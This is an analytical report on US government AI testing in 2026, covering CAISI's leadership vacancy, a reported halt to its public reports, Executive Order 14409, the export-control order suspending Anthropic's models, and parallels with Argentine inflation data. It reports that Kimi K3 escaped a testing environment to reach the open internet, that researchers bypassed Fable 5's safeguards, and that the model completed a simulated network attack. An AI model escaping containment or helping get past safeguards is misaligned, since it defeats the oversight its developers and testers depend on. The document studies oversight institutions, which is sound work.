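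Programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 or 12 points higher than others. This suggests that a fixed term might help the US centre, whose director has none. However, only 7 percent of the observations involved fixed terms, and agencies that have them may be unusual in other ways.

The graders worked for the president, so any resulting bias should have favoured his appointees. More troubling, the gap was no longer statistically clear when Lewis used the official verdicts, such as "adequate" and "effective", instead of the numbers. He also advises caution in applying the result to small and little-known programmes, and the US centre is small.

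Lewis's average ratings may also underestimate how much an outsider, such as a director from an AI company, could contribute to AI testing, even after allowing for a conflict of interest. Knowing the bureau is a great advantage in running a grant programme that has worked the same way for decades. But the US centre has existed for only three years, and its testers need to understand models that companies have only recently finished.

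*The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2010) used the grades of 1,016 programmes and found that those run by people from the president's campaign or party scored below those run by other appointees or career professionals. This is the closest of these studies to a test of selection for loyalty, but it is only an indirect one, because a person can also work on a campaign because she agrees with the candidate's policies or wants a job.

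### What a vacancy costs

Piper and Lewis tested their argument about vacancies with a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated, from 1 to 5, how well their own agencies carried out their missions. They averaged the ratings for each of 77 agencies whose heads need Senate confirmation, then compared the averages with the number of months each agency had lacked a confirmed head since January 2017.

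An agency's rating was between 0.07 and 0.13 points lower for every year it lacked a permanent leader. Agencies without one for the full 42 months scored 0.25 to 0.46 points lower, and the larger figure is nearly one standard deviation of the agencies' scores. How often the leader changed had no clear effect, so an agency with four permanent heads in quick succession might do better than one that had the same stand-in for years.

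The link between vacancies and lower ratings is fairly weak before any adjustment, with a correlation of −0.17. Only 9 percent of the executives completed the survey, and they rated their own agencies. Presidents might also neglect agencies that were already struggling, so Piper and Lewis adjusted one set of estimates for a 2014 rating of each agency's workforce, and the link remained. In *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2026) avoided self-rating by asking executives to rate other agencies they worked with closely, and vacancies again went with lower ratings.

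These figures suggest that the vacancy at the US centre has done little harm so far. About four and a half months passed between Fall's resignation and early December, which at the higher rate would lower a rating by 0.05 points. If the post stayed empty until the presidential term ends in January 2029, the loss would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points. The study would not have included the centre, though, because the Commerce Department picks its director without a Senate vote. Raman has the authority of a confirmed NIST director, so he may be a stronger stand-in than most, but he has less time for the job.

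A vacancy can have advantages. Piper and Lewis point out that a career official who fills in may know the work better than a string of poorly qualified appointees, and that a president can use the time to find a better candidate. But the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago concludes that, on the whole, stand-ins hurt agencies' performance and accountability.

### When officials and presidents disagree

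The strongest evidence for choosing people who share the president's politics comes from government purchasing. Spenkuch and colleagues followed the officers who oversee federal contracts as the presidency changed parties. They compared each officer under a president of the same party with the same officer under a president of the other party, so differences in talent between Democrats and Republicans could not explain the result.

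Cost overruns were 8 percent larger than average when the officer and the president were on different political sides. For a $1 million contract that would typically run $100,000 over budget, the mismatch adds about $8,000. The published version of the study also reports longer delays.

Spenkuch and colleagues attribute this to morale, arguing that officials put less effort into a mission they do not share. The finding gives some support to presidents who suspect that their opponents in the civil service do worse work. Republican presidents have more reason to worry, since Democrats are the largest group among civil servants and are more heavily represented in senior posts.

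But a lack of motivation is different from sabotage, and an institute that dealt with it by replacing an experienced evaluator with a supporter of the president might gain a little effort but lose years of knowledge. It might do better to persuade the evaluator that the work still matters. That should be easier when the work is testing whether a model can help make a toxin than when it is a programme that the parties fight over.

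The purchasing records also cannot show whether officials who share the president's politics report bad news honestly. A motivated tester could run twice as many experiments and still tone down a result that would embarrass the White House.

Any gain in effort may not last. If a president fills an institute with supporters and the other party then wins the White House, those supporters will be mismatched with the new president, who will have the same morale problem the old one was trying to solve.

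## Stopping publication and redirecting reporting lines

An institute can keep its staff, budget, mission and director and still lose its public function if the government stops it from publishing. Suppose the minister in Corvia, the imaginary country with eighty testers, bans the testers from releasing reports. The testers still find the fault in the new model, and the company still fixes it. But a hospital choosing between two models cannot compare the models' test results, a rival company about to make the same mistake gets no warning, and legislators cannot tell whether the minister is ignoring her experts.

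Corvia's institute has lost neither formal authority nor capacity, so a scenario writer who counted its staff and completed tests would record no change.

### The instruction of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) summarised the story the next day. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was reportedly among the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

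The pause was meant to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier and which gave classified cyber testing to other agencies. Some officials reportedly thought the order assigned work the centre was already doing to a new group, so a dispute over who should do that work may have contributed to the pause. The White House did not confirm the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the *Journal* only that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda.

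The reported instruction had no end date. If "implemented" meant writing the voluntary testing framework the order called for, the pause should have ended in early August. MeriTalk, citing Axios, reported that the White House met that deadline but had not said what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. In November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

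That description is too broad. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, less than six weeks after the *Journal*'s story. Assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed on 23 July and in September. NIST also lists technical guidance the centre issued in the autumn. If the *Journal*'s sources were right, the pause either ended quietly within six weeks or exempted Chinese models.

Readers could not have detected a pause from the centre's website alone, because the centre had often gone months between assessments. It published its last assessment before the instruction, of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May and the next one eleven weeks later.

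### What went missing

Some information did disappear from the centre's reports. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre named the two American models it compared with the Chinese one. Six days later, it published the Kimi K3 results jointly with the British institute without naming the American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the best American models, which were unnamed, averaged 76.2 percent. Readers can't tell from these results which company makes the most dangerous model.

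Khanna, citing press reports, complained in August that the centre had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that in May the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements could have continued unchanged, but the public had less information about what the companies had agreed to.

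Detailed reports on American models were already scarce before June, so it is hard to measure how much the instruction changed. If officials stopped the centre from publishing a long report on an unreleased American model, outsiders might not know the report existed.

### Questions from Congress

The first objection came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator. In a letter dated 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He did not object to secret testing, and he praised the National Security Agency's expertise and wanted it to work with the centre. He considered the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models useful in the competition with China.

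Budd's letter makes it harder to dismiss the complaint as partisan, but its wording let White House officials decide what could safely be published. They could have met his request in full without publishing anything, if they judged that nothing was safe to publish.

On 4 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its wider handling of advanced AI, in a letter reproduced in the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They asked what each agency, including the centre, was responsible for and whether independent experts could take part in the testing, but they did not ask about the publication halt.

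The senators' main example of the harm secrecy can do is a Commerce Department order of 12 June. It required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a security concern that the department did not disclose. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions eighteen days later. According to the senators, officials eventually described the concern as a narrow jailbreak finding. Customers who had lost access had no published evaluation to help them judge whether such a finding justified the interruption or whether another interruption was likely.

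In his letter of 13 August to Lutnick, Khanna requested the specific justification for blocking the centre's reports and for removing the information on testing agreements. He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, the centre was to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", so Lutnick can argue that no particular report was required. Khanna set a deadline of 1 September, but as the senior member of the committee's minority party he could not compel an answer.

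### The case for secrecy

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates why officials might want to withhold results. The testers put the model inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The two institutes published this assessment four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model's weights. A criminal who read it would have learned that a model able to attack small, weakly defended networks would soon be free to download.

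The more detailed the published results, the more they could help attackers. A report that described the most effective jailbreak, or the kind of software in which a model found the most flaws, could save them weeks of trial and error. Results for an unreleased American model would also show foreign governments how far its developer had got. Some tests may draw on classified knowledge, so describing their questions about biological weapons would reveal what American intelligence knows about another country's programme.

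The usual reply is that an institute can publish its conclusions and withhold its methods. A company with a weakly defended network needs to know that attacks on it are getting easier, but it does not need the attack code. The Kimi K3 assessment mostly follows this rule. It gives scores, the number of attempts and the limits of the simulation, which had no active defenders and gave the model a way into the network at the start. These details do not explain how to carry out any of the 32 steps.

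Although "security" is in its name, UK AISI published similar results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that summer, with separate tests of specific cyber skills and of longer attacks on simulated networks. Both models had published weights, so attackers could already test them. The British example is therefore weaker evidence about models that only their developers hold.

Attackers can sometimes infer the method from the conclusion alone. If an institute announced that a new model could take over a particular brand of water-pump controller, hackers would know where to look. Computer security researchers usually handle this by delaying publication. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI institute could also wait while a developer repaired its safeguards. Waiting helps less with an open-weight model, because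 nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded, and the owners of vulnerable networks need the warning early.

Unlike a 90-day embargo, which ends whether or not the software maker likes the result, the pause reported in June had no end date. Officials could therefore extend it for any reason, including to avoid embarrassment.

The centre's later output also fits the security explanation poorly, although security can explain why the American models' names were removed. A government worried only about attackers would withhold cyber results first and propaganda results last, because knowing that a chatbot repeats Communist Party slogans does not help anyone break into a network. Yet after June the centre published cyber results for three Chinese models and, if Khanna is right, nothing on propaganda. The omission may be innocent, because the Kimi K3 work was preliminary and used only a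 few tests, and the testers may have put the most urgent subject first.

### Reporting to a White House office

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. According to the story, which ABC News carried, the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but issued a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. In October, Reuters had relayed a report by The Information that officials from the centre were to move to the White House.

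The centre has never been legally independent, and White House staff could always ask for its results, although the story calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department.

The new arrangement could still matter because political staff may see results earlier. Under the formal arrangement, an awkward finding would normally go from the testers to the director of NIST and then to the commerce secretary. If a White House aide reads early drafts, she can object to a sentence before anyone outside the team knows what it originally said. An informal request may also leave no written order for Congress or an auditor to examine. The critics in the story gave no example of a finding that had changed.

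There is a reasonable argument that direct contact with the White House might give testers more influence. Transformer, which criticises the administration for sidelining the centre, complains that the American system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes. During the dispute over Anthropic's models in June, for instance, a tester on the phone with the president's staff could have explained how narrow the jailbreak was before the government restricted access.

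Reporting directly to political leaders might also bring money. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary in 2023. This closeness to the prime minister did not prevent the institute from publishing long technical reports. In the United States, a president can ask for more money but Congress has to provide it, and the American centre's budget had not grown by November.

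The centre therefore loses less by reporting to the White House if it can also publish its results, because outsiders can then see whether officials act on them. If it can report only to the White House, the people with the strongest political interest in a result also decide who else sees it.

| Reported event | What the report rests on |
|---|---|
| Officials told the centre to pause its public reports in June 2026 | Unnamed sources in *The Wall Street Journal* |
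| Cairncross was one of them, and the reason was security | The same unnamed sources |
| The centre published assessments of Chinese models after June | The centre's own website |
| The Kimi K3 assessment did not name the American models | The published assessment |
| The centre stopped publishing findings on propaganda | Khanna's letter, which cites press reports |
| Staff were asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials who spoke to the Associated Press |

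A scenario writer should treat the June instruction and the informal reporting as probable rather than established, because both rest on unnamed sources. Such sources can be accurate, and current staff have good reason not to give their names. Khanna's questions should not count as separate confirmation of the halt, since he relied on the same press coverage.

### Inflation figures in Argentina

A government can go further than stopping publication and interfere with the findings themselves, as Argentina's did. In early 2007, the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute, INDEC. Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic trade, had been pressing the institute about its inflation figures, and Bevacqua said she had refused to give him the confidential list of shops where it collected prices. INDEC kept publishing a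 monthly inflation rate under new managers.

Alberto Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, checked those figures against online prices. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded daily prices from the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. He combined each country's prices into an index and compared it with the official one.

In Argentina, the index of online supermarket prices rose by about 20 percent a year, while the official rate averaged about 8 percent. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online and official indexes were close. If Argentina's gap arose simply because online supermarket prices rise faster than other prices, Cavallo should have found a similar gap in the other four countries.

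Groceries that cost 100 pesos would cost 131 pesos after three and a half years of 8 percent annual inflation, but 189 pesos at 20 percent. A worker whose wages had risen with the official index could therefore buy about 31 percent less than before, even though the official figures showed no loss. The government also paid less to investors who held bonds linked to official inflation.

Understating prices also lowered INDEC's official poverty rate, which it calculated from the cost of a basket of goods. Its last rate under the old system was 4.7 percent, for the first half of 2013, when the Catholic University of Argentina's survey found that roughly a quarter of people were poor. INDEC stopped publishing poverty figures in 2014. When it resumed in 2016 under a new government, it reported 32.2 percent. The economy and the method had both changed by then, so manipulation does not account for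 the whole difference.

The government also tried to silence the people who checked its work, and in 2011 it fined private economists, including Bevacqua, for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress then began announcing an average of the private estimates, because parliamentary immunity protected them from fines. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over the quality of its data, the first time it had taken that step against any member.

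*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) found that many Argentine households corrected for the bias in the official inflation rate during these years instead of ignoring the rate. When the official rate rose, they still expected higher inflation. They could correct for the bias only because they had other estimates, and their own shopping, from which to judge its rough size.

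### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The American case is much less serious so far. On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, and claimed without evidence that the figures had been rigged to make him look bad. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 the year before.

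The revisions were unusually large, but they arose from the bureau's ordinary practice of publishing a first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, then updating it as late answers arrive. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to run the bureau in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. He explained that a commissioner sees the monthly numbers only after the staff have finished them, so McEntarfer would have had little chance to change them.

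Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, became acting commissioner, and the bureau continued to publish bad news. Its September report showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss of 13,000. A few days later, the bureau estimated that it had overcounted employment in the year to March 2025 by 911,000 jobs. The White House presented that number as proof that the bureau was failing. The monthly survey had been badly wrong, but the bureau found the error itself through a routine annual comparison with employers' tax records.

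Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni to succeed McEntarfer. Antoni was an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and had criticised the bureau's figures. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September after doubts among Republican senators. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau's own staff. There is no public evidence that anyone altered the jobs figures, either before the dismissal, as Trump claimed, or after it.

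The dismissal still did harm. When the bureau next reports strong job growth, some investors will wonder whether its staff were afraid to report anything else, and the president will find it harder to persuade them that the good news is true. The staff also now know that their chief may be fired after a bad month. But in a scenario, a dismissal like this need not lead to false figures. Argentina's government replaced the people who compiled the index, whereas most of the people who compiled the US jobs figures stayed and continued to use the same methods.

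### Why outsiders can check prices but not unreleased models

Cavallo could check Argentina's inflation because shops show their prices to everyone. He could collect them with software, without permission from the government or the supermarkets. American jobs figures are harder to check because payroll records are private, but the payroll company ADP publishes its own monthly estimate of private-sector employment, and state governments collect tax records from nearly every employer. If a commissioner invented a million jobs, the published total would eventually conflict with those tax records.

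An unreleased AI model exists only on the computers of its developer and any partners the developer has chosen. Suppose the US centre found that such a model could help an amateur make a toxin, and an official rewrote the result. To check the rewritten result, an outside chemist would need access to a copy of the model with reduced safeguards, which the developer has no duty to give her.

Even with access, she might get a different answer for innocent reasons. An AI model's score depends on which tools it can use, how many attempts it gets and how long it can work. The testers of Kimi K3 allowed it 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes) for each attempt at the network attack. With far fewer, it might never have finished. Prices are easier to check, because two people in the same shop on the same day should find the same price for milk.

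Ordinary users also cannot correct for the bias as Argentine shoppers did. Shoppers notice when the price of milk doubles, but someone who uses a chatbot to write emails cannot tell from that whether it could help design a pathogen. If the government hid evidence that it could, the public might first find out from an attack.

Outsiders can check a model much more thoroughly once a company publishes its weights. In August 2026, as Khanna noted in his letter, security researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet. They did not need the British or American institute to discover this. So outsiders can most easily check the Chinese models that the US centre still reports on, while official findings are hardest to replace for unreleased American models.

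Selective publication can mislead readers more than complete silence. Suppose an institute tests ten models and three fail. If officials block two of the three bad reports, the public sees eight reports, only one of which shows a failure. The apparent failure rate is 12.5 percent instead of 30 percent. Every published report is accurate, so readers cannot discover the problem by checking them. They would need to know that the institute had tested ten models, and the US centre has published only a total.

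A second institute with its own access to the same models could reveal some omissions. The British institute has tested unreleased American models alongside the US centre, and British ministers have less reason to protect an American company from embarrassment. But the institute needs the company's permission to test its models, and it might hesitate to publish something the US government wanted to keep quiet.

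## Moving the work to security agencies

In 2026, officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing, and the president gave part of its work to intelligence and security agencies. These changes alone could suggest that American oversight of AI was collapsing. But a government letter also forced Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models in June, which could equally suggest that the government had more control over AI than ever.

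Both could be right, because a government can gain coercive power while it learns nothing new and its evaluators lose independence. *Coercive power* is the ability to make a company do something it would rather not do, such as delay a release. It may come from a law or from a threat to cancel a contract. Capacity determines what officials can find out, and independence determines whether politicians or companies can distort the findings.

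Suppose Talland, the imaginary country whose institute has two administrators, lets its minister switch off any AI model by private letter. The minister now has more power over companies than Corvia's minister, but still has nobody to tell her which models are dangerous. When one company complains about a rival's model, she has to decide on her own whether to believe it.

### Executive Order 14409

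Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May 2026 but postponed the signing because he did not support parts of the text, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He signed it on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed order as nearly identical to a draft that leaked the day after the postponement, so Trump's objections may have changed little.

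The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

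A company that is close to finishing a model can ask the government whether the model counts as covered. If it does, the company may give government testers access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as a bank that wants to find security holes in its software before criminals do. The company and the government choose those partners together, and a general release can follow.

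The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered only two would still be taking part. The order also sets out no procedure for a bad test result. If the testers thought a model too dangerous to release, they could try to persuade the company to hold it back, but the order would not let them block the release. Trump also ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

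| Task | Who leads or decides | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House offices, and Commerce through NIST's director |
| Setting the threshold for a covered model | Director of the NSA | National cyber director, president's science adviser, CISA's director and Pentagon officials |
| Running a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry |
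| Issuing binding security directives for civilian agencies | CISA | White House offices |
| Prosecuting people who use AI to hack | Attorney general | Nobody named |

The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department about the design, but Commerce is not among the officials the NSA's director consults about the threshold, even though the department's centre was already testing models' cyber abilities.

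Only the hacking tests clearly moved to the security agencies. The order gave none of them the job of testing for biological or chemical dangers, and that testing remained one of the centre's duties. A model that could help an amateur make a toxin but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities.

CISA received several new tasks a year after losing about a third of its staff, and the order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse it was supposed to lead. The CRS report also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the testers run out of time.

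### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the framework, but the White House would not disclose who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia went to the White House on 4 August and agreed to the arrangement. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the document the companies reviewed as a draft. The final version was still unpublished in September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

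Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. This reason is weaker for the rules of the process, such as how a company can dispute a result.

A public threshold is possible. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts the classified American process with the EU's public criteria. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so a start-up can work out in advance whether the rule applies. An American start-up that was not at the August meeting may have to ask the government, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA holds two rival companies to the same standard.

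The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Hale (2026) reported the case on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, and the two sides reached an agreement that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group, declining to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government may have a sound legal reason, since the act exempts properly classified material. Still, the companies that agreed to the framework know much more about it than the public it is meant to protect.

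### The June order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

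Lutnick used export control law. In an "is-informed" letter, the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell semiconductors to China. Lutnick cited one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that covers exports with an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

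According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or remote access to one as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website, the department had taken the view that remote access to software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

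Ten days earlier, Trump had told agencies not to read his order as authorising a compulsory licence. The two actions do not formally conflict, because his restriction applied to only one section of the order and another section preserved departments' existing legal powers. But a developer who had read the June order as a promise that testing would be voluntary now had to reconsider.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the stated reason was officials' fear that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. The letter gave no technical details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

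Anthropic says that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own older and weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published any test of it.

The administration blamed Anthropic's behaviour as well as its model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained about how the company had responded to the problem and said the experience had damaged trust. Officials may have tried persuasion first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

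On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the fault (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

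On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the licence requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests.

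Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant amount of computing power for the testers' research. It presented these promises as an expansion of nearly two years of cooperation. But a company that has just lost access to its customers has a strong reason to be generous, so the promises also show how coercive power can lead to more technical capacity for the government. They also make the testers more dependent on a company they test.

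### Who judged the risk?

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reported that members pressed him on whether the bureau had done its own analysis. Kessler replied that another part of the department was responsible for that work, and named the US centre.

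His answer suggests a more important role for the centre than the executive order does. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they had reached that view of the old safeguards by 12 June, Lutnick either overruled them or did not ask them. If they reached it later, he withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people before his own testers had finished.

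Kessler declined to confirm or deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. Amazon was a partner in Anthropic's programme for network defenders and also sells its own AI models, so its warning could have been public-spirited, self-interested or both. An evaluator that can repeat the test is the best protection against acting on a competitor's exaggeration. The government had such an evaluator, but nobody has said publicly whether Lutnick used it in time.

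### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump took a much lighter approach in the autumn. On 29 September, the day he changed the government's official term for AI, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

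None of those layers requires a government tester. A company could presumably choose the US centre as its outside evaluator, but it could also hire a firm that wants repeat business. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws, so companies have some reason to keep their promises. Amodei called the accord "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

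Five days after the accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

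At least five agencies and several White House offices had a part in AI security by the summer, and putting these officials in one group could help them coordinate. If a test revealed a serious danger, Clayton could take it to the president the same day. But the announcement gave the group no testers or new legal powers, and it listed nobody from NIST. Since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss even the trade commission's chairman at will, so none of the named members has much protection if he brings Trump an unwelcome result.

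### What security agencies do better

The NSA employs many people to find software flaws. They already hold the security clearances that CISA's recruits spent months waiting for, and they can compare an AI model's attacks with the methods that foreign spies use. A civilian office with $10 million a year could not hire a comparable team. The Commerce Department's export bureau also has more money. It asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, and the higher figure is about thirty times the centre's whole budget.

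The earlier arrangement also had weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 testing agreements did not provide for public transparency or include all the leading developers. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the June order and a national security memorandum issued the same week as signs that the administration had become more cautious. The memorandum requires testing of AI systems across the national security agencies and bans their use for unlawful surveillance of Americans. Government testing may therefore have grown in 2026 even if the centre's share of it shrank.

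Coercive power can also make voluntary testing work better. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A developer that might have ignored the centre would be more hesitant to ignore the bureau.

### Rewards and punishments for companies

Kessler's remark also supports the main objection to this arrangement, because a company that takes part to avoid an unexplained penalty is hardly participating voluntarily. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied equally to everyone. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

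Companies can read a public rule to find out what they have to fix, but when the government regulates by private letter, they may conclude that they need to stay friendly with whoever signs the letters. Anthropic had particular reasons to do so, because the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that open hostility from the administration, or the risk that the government might switch off Anthropic's models again, could have obstructed the sale.

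The government can also reward companies by helping a developer choose its trusted partners, the banks, utilities and security firms that get a powerful model first. A security firm with a month's head start could find flaws in its customers' systems while its rivals waited for access. Officials might choose partners purely by need, but outsiders can't check this unless the officials publish the list and their criteria.

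Just Security mentions speculation that the government targeted Anthropic in June because of the Pentagon dispute. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers that same month at the government's request. This counts against the theory because it shows that officials were worried about more than one company's models. But OpenAI received a request before a general release, while Anthropic received an order after one. The difference could reflect hostility, Anthropic's earlier refusal to withdraw Fable 5, or the timing of Amazon's report.

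Security agencies are no better protected from politics than the centre. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without publicly explaining why. A successor who sets the threshold for covered models knows that he could lose his job the same way. Because the threshold is classified, few people would notice if he moved it to suit a favoured company.

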